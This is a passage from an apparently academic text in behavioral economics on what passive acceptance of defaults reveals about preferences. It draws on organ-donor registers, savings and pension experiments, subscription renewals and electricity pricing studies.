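| Someone else decides | 0.78 million (11%) | 0.69 million (19%) |

Before the change, 55 percent of those who had registered said yes. Of the 3.7 million additional choices a year later, 55 percent were refusals. These are net changes, so they also reflect deaths and changes of mind, but those are too few to matter much. An analyst who assumed in early 2020 that unregistered people would choose as registered people had would have expected about 1.2 million new refusals, not 2 million.

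A simple model, which Felder and Abbasi take from the economists Abadie and Gay, helps to explain why. Let *v* be how much better off a person feels as a donor than as a non-donor, so that *v* is positive for people who want to donate and negative for people who do not. Let *c* be the burden of registering a choice, such as the trouble of filling in the form or thinking about death. Under opt-in, people register only if *v* is greater than *c*. Under opt-out, they register an objection only if *v* is below −*c*. Anyone whose *v* lies between −*c* and *c* stays silent under both rules, and so counts as a non-donor under opt-in and a donor under opt-out.

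In this model, silence still gives some information about a person's preferences, depending on the default. People who stay silent under opt-in do not favor donation strongly enough to register, though they may object strongly. Silence under opt-out rules out a strong objection, but the person may be very keen to donate. The Dutch change gave people who strongly objected a new reason to register their objection, and many evidently did. Those who stayed silent should on average object less than those who registered an objection.

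But the model assumes that everyone has read the letters and weighed the two options. People who never opened the letters could have any value of *v*, including a strongly negative one. Felder and Abbasi also assume that families generally accept the default when the dead person left no instructions, which is hard to reconcile with the British figures.

### People who later left the "no objection" code

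The choices of people who eventually decide are another indication of what the silent group wants. CBS's *Over 4 million people withhold consent for organ donation* reports that between January 2022 and January 2024, nearly 35,000 people moved from "no objection" to refusal, while 16,000 moved to active consent. Of the people who made one of these two moves, 69 percent refused.

This overstates how many silent people object, for the same reason as in the model. Among people with the code, those who object have much more reason to change it than those willing to donate, who already count as giving permission and would gain little beyond a clearer message for their family.

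Over the two years, about 20,000 people changed an active consent to a refusal, or 0.4 percent of those who had said yes. The 35,000 who moved from "no objection" to refusal were about 1.1 percent of that group. Silent adults were therefore about two and a half times as likely to switch to refusal as those who had said yes. A "no objection" entry appears to be a less reliable sign of willingness than a stated yes, although almost nobody in either group changed their entry.

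The evaluators also surveyed 1,115 people with a "no objection" entry about their reasons. Respondents could give more than one.

- 40 percent had no objection and had deliberately recorded nothing.
- 26 percent found the choice difficult.
- 19 percent had not thought about it yet.
- 14 percent preferred not to think about it.
- 11 percent wanted their relatives to choose.
- 11 percent did not think it necessary to record a choice.

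Only 1 percent said they had not known that they could choose. Most Dutch adults knew the rule, too. Asked what happens to someone who records nothing, 69 percent said that the person automatically becomes a donor and 16 percent named the "no objection" entry.

The evaluators add the 40 percent to the 11 percent who saw no need to record a choice and conclude that about half of the group chose the code deliberately. People could give several reasons, so the two groups may overlap, and the true share could be anywhere between 40 and 51 percent. This is still good evidence that passive acceptance is a real decision for a large minority. For many of the others, it is not. The register has a separate option for people who want their relatives to choose, so the entries of the 11 percent who want this do not match their wishes.

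The survey probably missed some of the people who were most important to reach, since someone who ignores two government letters may not join a research panel either. Doctors told the evaluators that some people cannot read the letters well, and that others distrust the government so much that they will neither register nor donate.

### How many silent Dutch adults would refuse

In 2025, according to CBS, 4.78 million Dutch adults had consented, 4.33 million had refused, 1.49 million had left the decision to someone else, and 3.33 million had registered no choice and were recorded as having "no objection". Refusals made up 41 percent of the 10.6 million recorded choices. If the adults who registered no choice would choose in the same proportions as those who did, about 1.4 million of them would refuse, 1.5 million would consent and half a million would leave the decision to someone else.

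Silent adults may be more or less likely to refuse than registered ones. Their demographics are one reason to expect more refusals. Thirty-seven percent of adults of non-Dutch origin have the code, compared with 22 percent of adults of Dutch origin. Adults of non-Dutch origin who register also refuse far more often, at about 70 percent compared with 37 percent. If silent people in each group refused at the same rate as registered people in that group, the estimate would rise from 1.4 million to about 1.5 million. Adults with less education are also more likely to be silent and more likely to refuse when they register, which would push the estimate up further.

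On the other hand, people who object have had a strong reason to register since 2020, and 2 million more of them did so within about a year. The 40 percent who told the survey they had deliberately left the code in place would presumably not refuse if they had to choose. If none of them refused and the rest did so at the 41 percent rate, about 800,000 people would refuse.

The evaluation itself gives a much lower figure, concluding that about 5 percent of people with the code, or roughly 165,000, do not want to be donors. It is hard to judge how firm this number is because none of the reasons listed in the survey results corresponds to this group. It is also an estimate of people who already know they don't want to donate, while the 1.4 million is an estimate of how people would answer if they had to. Someone who has never thought about donation could be counted in the 1.4 million but not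 in the 165,000.

One figure is about eight times the other, and the register cannot narrow the gap because the entry is the same for everyone in the group. Extrapolating from registered adults means assuming how they differ from silent ones, and the Dutch experience in 2020 suggests that the difference can be large. A better estimate would need a random sample of silent adults, all of them required to answer. Even then, some of those who now find the choice too difficult would form a preference only because they were asked, so their answers would not show what they had wanted while silent.

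## Experiments on why people keep the default

People who keep a default may have put off deciding, taken the default as advice, or liked the option, and researchers can't reliably tell which from payroll records or donor registers. Experimenters can learn more by removing one possible cause of inaction and seeing whether people then start to act.

### Savings defaults in Afghanistan

Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, tested several causes on the same group of people. They worked with Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator, which already paid its staff through their phones. At the start of 2015, Roshan gave 949 employees a new savings account. Each employee was randomly assigned a default contribution of 0 or 5 percent of salary and, separately, a company match of 0, 25 or 50 percent of whatever they saved over six months.

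Anyone could choose a contribution between 0 and 10 percent and change it at any time. The account paid no interest, in keeping with Islamic principles. Employees could withdraw their own money whenever they liked, but they lost the company's match if they did so early.

After two paydays, 28 percent of employees with the 0 percent default were saving, compared with 68 percent of those with the 5 percent default. This default effect of 40 percentage points was present at every level of match.

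| Company match | Saving, default 0% | Saving, default 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 48% |
| 25 percent | 27% | 71% |
| 50 percent | 57% | 86% |

Raising the default contribution above 0 without a match got 48 percent of employees to save, while offering a 50 percent match and leaving the default at 0 got 57 percent to save. The economists therefore estimated that the default raised participation about as much as a 50 percent match. A 25 percent match was enough to raise the average contribution as much as the default did, because most people who signed up on their own chose the maximum contribution of 10 percent.

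Only 6 of 472 employees actively chose 5 percent when it was not their default. Yet 36 percent of those who started at 5 percent with no match were still there at the end of the study, and the share was almost the same among those with a match. If most of them had weighed their options, a 50 percent match should have changed how many stayed.

### Ruling out advice, paperwork and forgetting

The lottery was meant to rule out the common explanation that employees take a default as their employer's recommendation. Roshan's staff explained the lottery in a compulsory training session, and in the final survey 75 percent of respondents said they believed the company had assigned the matches at random. When the economists asked 428 employees why they had or had not changed their contribution, nobody mentioned the employer. Those who kept the default most often said that they could not afford to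 save, did not want to take part or were happy with the default.

Those answers probably reflected some employees' preferences, but inability to save can't explain why so many more people were saving in one group than in the other. Chance alone had decided who started at 0 and who started at 5 percent, so the two groups should have contained about the same number of people who could not afford to save.

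Paperwork was not much of an obstacle either, since employees could change their contribution by calling, emailing, texting or visiting the personnel department. In a survey, 87 percent said they fully understood the account, but only a little over 70 percent knew they could change their rate by phone, so confusion may have kept a few people from changing it.

To test whether employees had forgotten about the account, the economists called a random half of them for monthly surveys about their finances. They also sent some employees a text message with their current contribution and the number to call to change it. Later, they had the personnel department offer a financial consultation to a random half, in which a staff member would calculate how much the employee would end up with at different contribution rates. The table gives the share who switched on the day of each event or the day after.

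| Event | Employees | Switched |
|---|---|---|
| First payday | 943 | 2.3% |
| Phone survey | 441 | 0.7% |
| Text reminder | 224 | 2.7% |
| Offer of a consultation | 469 | 11.5% |

An employee who gets a text about her contribution and still does nothing has probably not forgotten about it. Her inaction is then somewhat better evidence of what she prefers than it was before the reminder, but she may still not know what she wants.

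The consultation suggests that many employees were in that position. Of the 54 people who switched, 47 had asked for help with the calculations, and 49 raised their contribution. People who were already thinking of switching may have been more likely to ask for help, so this link is weaker evidence than the random offer. The offer also let employees switch during the call, so it made acting easier as well as thinking. Nearly nine in ten of those who got the offer did not switch, as Blumenstock and colleagues acknowledge when they call the treatment heavy-handed.

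### Why people put off thinking about it

The economists combine this mental effort with present bias, the extra weight on today's costs that kept the employee in the earlier pension example from returning her form. In their model, *β* is the weight a person gives to anything in the future compared with today, *v* is the reward for switching, which always comes later, and *c* is the burden of working out what to do. Switching today is worth *βv* − *c* to her. Suppose that waiting until tomorrow would lose her a small part *d* of the reward. Switching tomorrow then looks worth *β*(*v* − *d*) − *βc*, because the burden is now in the future too. She prefers to wait whenever

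*d* < *c*(1 − *β*)/*β*.

With *β* = 0.67, she waits if she loses less from a day's delay than about half the burden of working things out. If she wrongly expects to be free of this bias tomorrow, she can repeat this reasoning every day. The condition does not depend on the total reward *v*, so she may keep putting off a switch that would make her much better off, as long as she loses little from each day's delay. Such procrastination is therefore almost no evidence of how much she would gain by leaving the default.

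Blumenstock and colleagues tested whether procrastinators were the ones who stayed by measuring each employee's *β* with offers of real payments at different dates. Employees at the tenth percentile (*β* = 0.67) were 9 percentage points more likely to be at the default after two months than those at the ninetieth (*β* = 1.36). No other personal characteristic they examined, including salary and education, changed the size of the default effect.

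This is good evidence that present bias plays a part, though not a large one by this measure. Differences in *β* account for about 1 percent of the variation in who stayed, and the same estimates imply that 59 percent of employees with no present bias (*β* = 1) would still have been at their default. A noisy measure of *β* would make present bias look less important than it is. Even so, many employees must have stayed for other reasons, and the effort of comparing options can keep someone at a default even without present bias.

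The economists also varied the timing of the consultation. Seventy-three percent of employees accepted when it was immediate and 79 percent when it was a week later, a difference that could easily be due to chance. As the theory predicts, the delay raised acceptance more among present-biased employees than among others, by about 18 percentage points, but this result was no longer statistically significant once the economists controlled for other differences between employees.

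At the end of the six months, Roshan ended the matches and required each employee to say whether they wanted to go on saving. In the group that had started at 0 percent with no match, only 1 of 161 people had been saving after the first two paydays, but 34 percent now said yes. If those who said yes had wanted to save all along, people who wanted to save were almost as likely to stay at 0 as people who did not, so staying at 0 provided almost no evidence of what they wanted.

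Some of them may have come to like the idea only during those months. The defaults do seem to have changed people's minds. Fifty percent of employees who had started at 5 percent chose to continue, against 40 percent of those who had started at 0, and the 5 percent group were less likely to feel too short of money to save. Economists often treat a default as a frame, a feature of the situation that changes choices but not preferences. Here, people who had saved by default apparently learned that they could afford to, so the default they started with partly shaped their later choice.

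One man who started at 5 percent told the economists that he had meant to change his contribution in each of the six months but never found time to work out how a change would affect his budget. An analyst with only his payroll record would have seen six months of steady saving at 5 percent.

The account was a six-month savings scheme, not a pension, and Roshan's staff earned far more than most Afghans. The economists also could not rule out that employees saw any change from their starting point as a loss. The experiment can't show how much advice matters when an employer chooses the default, because the lottery largely removed advice as an explanation. It does show that a default can have about as large an effect as in American pension plans even when hardly anyone has reason to take it as a recommendation.

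### The same choice with and without a status quo

Forgetting, paperwork and procrastination all stop people from making a choice. An older set of experiments removed these obstacles by making everyone answer. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a questionnaire about imaginary decisions. In one decision, the student has inherited a large sum of money and must choose among four investments. In another version of it, the inheritance is already mostly in one of the four, and the student must decide whether to leave it there. Students given this version were told that taxes and fees for switching are insignificant.

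Municipal bonds attracted 32 percent of students in the neutral version, 47 percent when the inheritance was already in municipal bonds, and 21 percent when it was in something else. Some of these groups were very small, but the pattern held for most of the options in the questionnaire. Across all the questions, the economists summarized it in two equations. If NEUT is the share of people who choose an option in the neutral version, then

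share choosing it as the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83 × NEUT

share choosing it as an alternative = 0.83 × NEUT.

When half of people would choose an option in a neutral choice between two, about 59 percent choose it if it is the status quo. The advantage is largest for options few people would otherwise want, and smaller when people have a strong preference.

One simple explanation for these equations is that 17 percent of people keep the status quo whatever it is, while the other 83 percent choose as they would have without one. If so, someone who likes the status quo best would always keep it, and someone who prefers another option would keep it 17 percent of the time. The first person would be about six times as likely to keep it as the second, so keeping it would be fairly good evidence of a preference. In Afghanistan, where nobody had to answer, the corresponding ratio for staying at 0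 with no match was barely above one.

The students had to read the options and tick one, so the status-quo effect here did not come from a failure to act. Its causes must lie in how people compare options. One possible cause is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, which would make the drawbacks of switching count for more than the benefits. Samuelson and Zeckhauser doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared in questions that did not describe gains and losses, such as choosing the color of a car. Whether it is a mistake to favor the status quo in this way is a separate dispute.

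People may also keep an existing arrangement because they assume someone had a good reason for it. In one question, students acted as a water commissioner dividing scarce water between a town and its farmers. They gave the town an average of 153,000 acre-feet when the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 when the previous commissioner had given it 300,000. A student who thought the previous commissioner knew the job might sensibly stay close to the earlier allocation.

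The status-quo option always came first on the page, whereas the order varied in the neutral version, so its position may explain part of its advantage. Participants also had no money at stake. But Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the scenarios with American participants recruited online and found strong support for the effect in three of them, but not in the one about the color of the car.

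Samuelson and Zeckhauser also looked at real retirement savings. Each year, teachers could change how they divided their contributions between a bond fund and a stock fund at no cost. Almost all of those surveyed knew this, but only 28 percent had ever made a change. Most of those who had could give a reason, usually how the stock market had done, while very few of those who hadn't had a particular reason for not changing. Only one in three thought their original division had been an informed choice, so for many of the others, even that choice was weak evidence of what they wanted.

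### Defaults as advice

In *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) reported four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. They concluded that default effects arise partly because policymakers' choice of default can reveal what the policymakers think people should do.

This explanation requires that the people who set defaults tend to choose the option they favor, and that the people who face the default realize this. If a new employee thinks her company studied the question and enrolled everyone because a pension is good for most staff, her enrollment gives her a reason to stay that she would not have had if the default were not to enroll. She may read the form carefully, compare both options and decide to stay, with inertia playing no part.

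Her acceptance is then considered, but it depends on what she believes about the company. At the British company described earlier, employees who stayed at the 12 percent default missed an employer match that they could have earned by contributing more. An employee there who took 12 percent as expert advice was mistaken. Her decision to stay would show that she trusted her employer and wanted to save sensibly, but not that she wanted to contribute 12 percent.

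Advice is harder to interpret when the question is partly about values. An employer may well know more than its staff about investment returns, and a government may know more than its citizens about how many patients are waiting for a kidney. But the government doesn't know better than a particular person how she feels about what happens to her body. Someone who stays a donor because the law seems to recommend it may have learned that organs are needed, or she may have deferred on a question she would rather have answered herself.

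A lottery like Roshan's can test whether people keep a default because they take it as advice. If they keep it less often after learning that it was picked at random, some of them had been following it as advice. If they keep it just as often, they probably do so for some other reason.

### How observers interpret a default registration

Lin, Osman, Harris and Read ran three studies on how people interpret someone else's passive acceptance of organ donation; the abstract appears in Market Designer's *Family consent and opt-in versus opt-out organ donation* (2018). They told American and European participants about a dead person who was on the donor register and asked how likely it was that this person's "true wish" had been to donate. Each participant read about one of four systems, chosen at random: opt-in, opt-out, mandated choice (everyone has to say yes or no) or mandatory donation (everyone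 is on the register and nobody can refuse).

Participants thought the wish to donate was stronger under opt-in and mandated choice than under opt-out and mandatory donation. This was true whichever country they came from, so people who lived under an opt-out law did not simply see default registration as normal consent.

Their reasoning seems sound. Being on the register under mandatory donation is no evidence of what a person wanted, and under opt-out it is only weak evidence. Someone registered under opt-in or mandated choice had to take a step that people who don't want to donate would rarely take. The answers also fit the British figures, in which families supported donation far more often when their relative had stated a decision than when the law presumed one.

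In Queen Mary University of London's *Opt-out organ donation register unlikely to increase number of donations*, Lin predicts that an opt-out system in England would increase only the number of people on the register. The experiments support that prediction weakly, because participants judged a fictional stranger's wishes and did not have to decide whether to allow a donation. The evidence from countries that switched is also consistent with a modest rise in donors. The experiments do show that observers distinguish between two identical register entries when they know how each one arose.

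### How much default effects vary

No single correction for the default works everywhere. *When and why defaults influence decisions*, by Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), combined 58 studies with 73,675 participants. Columbia Business School reports their average effect as 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations, which is fairly large by the conventions of psychology.

But the studies' results varied widely, and many studies found no effect or a negative one. White and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, point out that the analysis had an *I*² of 98 percent, which means that almost all of the variation reflected real differences between studies, not chance differences in who took part.

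White and colleagues' own experiments suggest that time pressure is one source of this variation. In four experiments and an analysis that added four pilot studies, defaults that favored an action such as donating had a larger advantage when people had little time to decide, and a trivial advantage or none when they had longer. Accepting a default within a few seconds may therefore be weaker evidence of preference than accepting it after a minute's thought. But people who have a long time to decide may not spend it thinking about the question. Roshan's employees had six months, and about half of them never changed their contribution.

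Researchers also dispute whether published averages are too high. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which can inflate the average of published results. The dispute concerns nudges in general, which are changes in how choices are presented that leave the options open. Defaults are one kind of nudge. A 2022 analysis of 447 effects put the average at 0.43 standard deviations, according to Data Colada, a blog on research methods. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues re-analyzed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022) and got 0.04 after correcting for unpublished results. A separate correction by Szászi and colleagues gave −0.01, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026).

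Researchers have since applied the argument to other collections of studies. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about attempts to change environmental behavior without financial incentives.

Defaults may still have an effect even if the average is near zero. Critics objected that the studies were too different for any average to be meaningful, and Maier's group agrees in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* that this variation is an important issue. PsyPost reports that the group had already allowed in its original letter that some nudges might work even if the average one does not. The pension results are also hard to attribute to selective publication alone, since researchers found large effects in the complete payroll records of several firms and in a German reform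 that covered a whole class of workers.

The variation in default effects is a bigger problem for inferring preferences than the average effect. If a default has no effect, people end up with what they would have chosen anyway, so keeping it is as good evidence of preference as an active choice. But if it moves 40 percent of people, most of those who keep it may have wanted something else. An analyst needs to know the effect in the setting being studied, and an average from 58 mixed studies is a poor substitute.

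### What each cause implies about preference

Procrastination, mental effort and trust in advice can each lead the same person to keep whichever option is the default, but they differ in what else her inaction reveals. A procrastinator may already know that she wants to leave and, as in the model, may be giving up a great deal by staying. Someone who finds the options too hard to compare may have no settled preference yet. She may have decided that thinking about it isn't worth the effort, but she had to decide that before knowing what she stood to gain. Economists' estimates of the monetary value of these burdens depend heavily on which cause they assume.

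In *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, Goldin and Reck (2020) show that the reason people keep a default also matters when setting one. If people stay because leaving is a real burden to them, the best policy tends to be a default that few people need to leave. If they stay by mistake, it can be better to push them to choose actively. Either reason can produce the same default effect, so the size of the effect is not enough to determine which policy is better.

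A person who takes the default as advice has reached a view. She might choose the same option if someone made her decide today, and change her answer only if she learned that the default came from a lottery or from an employer trying to save money. A procrastinator could already know where the default came from and still need someone to make her decide.

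## What passive people choose when they have to decide

An organization can get passive people to decide by requiring an answer, or by letting an arrangement lapse unless they renew it. If they then choose what they had been getting by default, their inaction was a fair guide to their preference. But the new choice can also be a poor guide, because people can answer a compulsory question carelessly, and the way an organization asks can influence what they say.

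### A pension form that new employees had to return

Until November 1997, a large American financial company gave every new full-time employee a form asking whether they wanted to join its 401(k). They had to return it within 30 days, whether the answer was yes or no. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) reports that only about 5 percent failed to return it, although there was no penalty. The form came in a packet with legally required forms, and the personnel department reminded people who forgot it. The company treated an unreturned form as a no but did not publicize this.

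The company then moved its pension administration to the telephone. New employees no longer got the form, only a number to call if they wanted to join. As a side effect, this turned a required active choice into an ordinary opt-in plan. Carroll and colleagues compared employees hired in the first seven months of 1997 with those hired in the same months of 1998. After three months, 69 percent of those who had to answer were in the pension, against 41 percent of those who had to call to join.

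Suppose the two groups had similar wishes, and anyone who would call to join would also say yes on a form. Then of every 100 employees under opt-in, 41 joined, 28 did nothing but would have joined if they had had to answer, and 31 would have stayed out either way. Nearly half of the 59 who did nothing would therefore have joined. Doing nothing was still weak evidence of not wanting the pension, because employees who would have stayed out when asked were about two and a half times as likely to be outside the plan as those who would have joined (31 of 31, compared with 28 of 69). Some of the 31 may not have refused either, because this group includes people who never returned the form.

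Most of the difference between the two groups was delay. The gap in enrollment shrank to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half. The opt-in group took 30 months to reach 69 percent enrollment, which the group that had to answer reached in three months. Employees who had to answer were contributing an average of 4.8 percent of salary in their ninth month, counting those who contributed nothing, and the opt-in group took almost three years to catch up. Hardly anyone in either group left the pension after joining. People who joined under the deadline may have been happy with their decision, but leaving also takes action, so they may have stayed out of inertia.

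Carroll and colleagues checked whether the deadline had made people careless. If employees had been choosing more or less arbitrary numbers, the contribution rates of people with similar pay, age and family circumstances should have varied more than under opt-in. They varied about 13 percent less. But the economists acknowledge that this could also mean that employees in a hurry took less account of things only they knew, such as how much a spouse was saving.

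The form may also have encouraged people to say yes. Employees believed that if they declined, their next chance to join would come the following January, so those who were unsure had a reason to join now. Carroll and colleagues point out that if the deadline had only moved enrollments forward within the year, the two groups should have had equal enrollment rates after twelve months, but they did not. The researchers could not separate the effect of requiring an answer from that of using paper instead of the telephone. They also think compulsory choice suits contribution rates better than investments, because many employees know little about different kinds of assets. The fund an employee picks when she has to choose may be weak evidence of the risks she would accept if she understood them.

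### Asking again about organ donation

The pension comparison is between different people, but in *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation*, Kessler and Roth (2025) observed the same people who had previously failed to register as organ donors. They connected their experiment to the Massachusetts donor registry, so participants could change their real status. All 1,043 participants had a state driver's license, learner's permit or identity card, so they had already had a chance to register.

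Of the 377 people who were not on the donor registry, 102 (27 percent) joined when asked again. Of the 666 who were already on it, 6 left. Registration status was therefore a very reliable sign that registered people were willing to stay on, but a less reliable sign that unregistered people wanted to stay off. Some of the 102 may have said yes before, because Massachusetts asks people again when they renew their license and removes registered donors who do not confirm.

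Kessler and Roth also tested whether requiring people to answer affects registration. Half of the participants could tick a box to change their status or leave it blank and continue. The other half had to choose between two buttons, one for being on the registry and one for being off it. Among unregistered people, the registration rate was 2 to 4 percentage points lower when an answer was required, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment could have missed an effect of up to about 14 points in this group, but not one as large as the 37-point effect Johnson and Goldstein found when they asked people to imagine the decision.

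Data from three states support this. California and New York switched from an opt-in question to one that called for an answer, and Hawaii switched the other way. Kessler and Roth concluded in their 2014 working paper, *Don't Take 'No' For An Answer*, that California's change lowered registration. The later article still estimates a fall of 2 to 5 percentage points in California, but the combined estimate for the three states is close to zero. The New York and Hawaii results are less certain because registration in those states may have been moving differently from other states before the changes.

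Requiring an answer made a large difference to pension enrollment and almost none to donor registration, probably because the two opt-in procedures were so different. New employees had to remember to make a phone call. Participants in Massachusetts saw the question on the screen and could not put it off, because they had to click to continue even if they left the box blank. If many of those who left it blank had wanted to register, requiring a yes or no should have produced more registrations. In this setting, a blank box was therefore about as good a sign of not wanting to register as an explicit refusal.

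Other people may still interpret a blank box and a recorded "no" differently. Kessler and Roth asked 803 people online whether relatives should donate the organs of someone who had not registered. 38 percent said yes when the dead person had left an opt-in box blank, compared with 27 percent when the person had chosen "no". The question was hypothetical, but the result suggests a drawback of making people answer. A person who is unsure and would have left the box blank may have to record a refusal, which her family could later take to be firmer than it was. The clearer record does benefit someone who really objects.

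Answers also depended on what people read just before answering. In the first round of the experiment, showing some participants a list of the organs a person can donate raised registration by about 12 percentage points, though the estimate is imprecise. Someone who would say yes with the list and no without it may have had no settled preference.

People may also have registered to please the researchers. Almost the same share joined in the laboratory and online, which is somewhat reassuring, but the online participants knew the subject before agreeing to take part, and 81 percent of them were already donors. Thoughtless clicking seems to have been rare. When the researchers added a box for people who were 100 years old, only 2 of 308 participants ticked it, and none reported being close to that age.

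### Subscribers whose payment card expires

Most subscriptions renew themselves, so people may keep paying through inaction. When a card expires or is lost, the subscriber usually has to enter new details to keep the service. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) used these card replacements to study ten large American services through the records of a payment card network. Their main sample has about 635,000 subscriptions paid with a card that the bank replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up.

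In the two months around a card replacement, the services lost an average of 8 percent of their original subscribers per month, compared with 2 percent in other months. That is an extra 12 percent over the two months. One service lost more than 30 percent. People's purchases of groceries and gas soon returned to normal, so a general disruption in spending does not explain the losses.

Subscribers who entered their new details wanted the service enough to take that step. Those who left are harder to classify, because replacing a card reverses the default without forcing a choice, so doing nothing now ends the subscription. Some of them may have been content with the service but slow to update their details. About a fifth of accounts that stopped paying for two months or more, for whatever reason, later came back. Staying subscribed may not reflect a choice either, because some companies can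 obtain new card details automatically and their customers may not notice that the card has changed.

Einav and colleagues used two models to estimate how much the subscription services earn from inertia. In the first, subscribers overlook the payments, and inertia raises revenue by an average of 87 percent. In the second, they notice the payments but find canceling a burden, and the average increase is 120 percent. For a service with an 87 percent increase, 47 percent of revenue (0.87 of every 1.87 dollars) comes from people who would otherwise have left. With a 120 percent increase, the share is 55 percent.

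Services differ widely around the average. In the inattention model, inertia accounts for about 12 percent of revenue at one service and 70 percent at another, where subscribers stay for 14 months on average but would leave after 4 if they were always attentive. A month's payment is therefore much better evidence that a subscriber wants the first service than the second. The strength of this evidence also depends on who is paying. Cardholders who had taken a cash advance, an expensive form of borrowing that economists treat as a sign of low financial sophistication, were more likely to leave when their card changed.

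These estimates take the original subscribers as given. If people expect to forget to cancel, some will avoid signing up, and a payment network has no record of them.

### Readers who expect to forget to cancel

A European newspaper's experiment did include people who stayed away. *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026) followed 1.4 million readers who had reached the newspaper's limit on free reading. The newspaper offered each a two- or four-week trial, free or for €0.99. For some, chosen at random, the trial became a paid subscription unless they canceled. For the others, it ended unless they clicked once to renew.

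After the trial, both groups faced the same prices: €19.99 a month for two months and then €34.99. In the first month, at least 23 percent of readers who had taken an auto-renewing trial were subscribed only because it had renewed itself. This estimate assumes that anyone who accepted such a trial would also have accepted one that ended automatically. These extra subscribers left slowly. Miller and colleagues estimate that a reader who no longer wanted the subscription had an 85 percent chance each month of failing to cancel it. At that rate, about half of these readers would still be paying after four months and one in seven after a year.

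Records of website visits suggest that many readers whose subscriptions renewed automatically were getting nothing for their money. More than half of them did not visit at all in the two weeks after the trial, much like readers who had let a trial without automatic renewal end. Two weeks is a short time, and someone might keep a subscription for an election or a long holiday. Still, adding usage data to payment records can distinguish a subscriber who reads every morning from one who has forgotten that she subscribes.

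Many readers expected that they might fail to cancel. Auto-renewal reduced the number who subscribed during the trial period by 35 percent, and the number who had subscribed at any point by the end of the study, 20 months after the trials, by 23 percent. Miller and colleagues estimate that 46 percent of readers were prone to leaving unwanted subscriptions in place, and that 92 percent of these knew it. A reader who turned down the trial for this reason may have wanted to read the newspaper for a few weeks, but the newspaper's records don't distinguish her from someone with no interest in it. A reader who accepted, knowing that she might forget to cancel, took the risk of paying for later months, but that doesn't mean she wanted them.

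Looking only at people who took the trial would give a very misleading picture. Among them, auto-renewal increased the number who became paying subscribers for at least a month by 1,200 percent. But people unaware of their own inertia were up to five times as common in this group as among readers in general, and the group excludes everyone the contract put off.

Over the 20 months after the trial, 7 percent fewer people subscribed in the auto-renewal group, although both groups could by then get the same contracts. The missing subscribers seem to have included people who would have read a lot. Miller and colleagues suspect that the offer caused resentment, which they call "spite". All these results come from one newspaper, where fewer than 1 in 200 of these readers ever subscribed, so other companies' customers may respond differently.

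### Households that could respond to a new electricity price

A person who stays with a default may later have to make choices that depend on it, which can show whether she has noticed it. Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues (2020), in *Default Effects and Follow-On Behavior*, studied an experiment by Sacramento's public electricity company. In one new pricing plan, electricity cost 75 cents per kilowatt-hour between 4 and 7 p.m. on twelve summer days that the company announced at least a day ahead. At all other times, it was slightly cheaper than the standard rate of about 9 cents for the first 700 kilowatt-hours a month. The company invited some randomly chosen households to join and enrolled others unless they objected.

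About 20 percent of households joined when invited, while 96 percent stayed when enrolled by default. The economists call households "passive" if they would neither join when invited nor leave when enrolled. The economists can't identify individual passive households, because in the default group these look just like households that would have joined anyway. But random assignment lets the economists work out the passive households' average response by subtraction.

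During the expensive hours, the invitation reduced electricity use by an average of 0.129 kilowatt-hours per hour across all invited households, including those that did not join. Default enrollment reduced it by 0.305. The difference of 0.176 comes from passive households, which made up about 73 percent of the total after allowing for people who left during the study, so they saved an average of 0.176 / 0.73 = 0.24 each. A similar calculation gives 0.66 for households that chose to join.

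Passive households therefore responded a little over a third as much as those that opted in. This comparison assumes that keen households respond equally strongly whether they sign up or the company enrolls them. If the act of signing up made them try harder, the method understates the passive households' response.

At least some of the passive households must have known about the plan, since people who never noticed a price can't respond to it. The average response doesn't show how many. Perhaps a third of them responded as strongly as the households that had opted in and the rest ignored the plan, or nearly all of them made a small change. The passive households responded more in the second summer, while the households that had opted in responded less, so some passive households may have started paying attention only after a year.

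A household that changes how it runs its air conditioning because of the plan, and stays in it, gives better evidence of being content than one that has never looked at its bill. Households could return to the standard price at any time, but only about 7 percent of those still in the plan at the start of the first summer did so over two summers, whether they had chosen the plan or the company had enrolled them. The similar rates suggest that the households enrolled by default were not much less happy with the plan than those that chose it. Some of them probably stayed through inattention, however, because more of them left after the company sent a reminder before the second summer.

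Fowlie and colleagues used each household's earlier consumption to calculate what it would pay under the new prices if it kept using electricity the same way. Of the households that opted out, 48 percent would have paid less by staying, and the calculated savings barely predicted who took part. The amounts were under $10 a month for 96 percent of households, and some people may have been willing to give that up to avoid thinking about the price of electricity on hot afternoons. Their refusal is good evidence that they did not want the plan, but not that it would have cost them money.

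## Estimating inattention and switching costs from people who stay

Few organizations run experiments like Sacramento's, so economists usually have only records of who stayed and who left. They apply statistical models to these records to estimate how many people stayed because they liked what they had, how many never looked at the alternatives, and how many looked but found leaving too much trouble.

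### Two explanations for a low switching rate

In the simplest version of these models, two things have to happen before a person switches. She has to consider the alternatives, and one of them has to beat her current option by more than the switching cost, the burden of leaving. If *a* is the chance that she considers the alternatives in a given year, and *s* is the chance that one of them then beats her current option by more than the cost, then

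chance of switching = *a* × *s*.

Suppose that 10 percent of an insurer's customers leave each year. Very different values of *a* and *s* fit that figure.

| Customers who consider the alternatives (*a*) | Share of those who switch (*s*) | Switching rate | Share of stayers who had considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| 32% | 31% | 10% | 24% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 0% |

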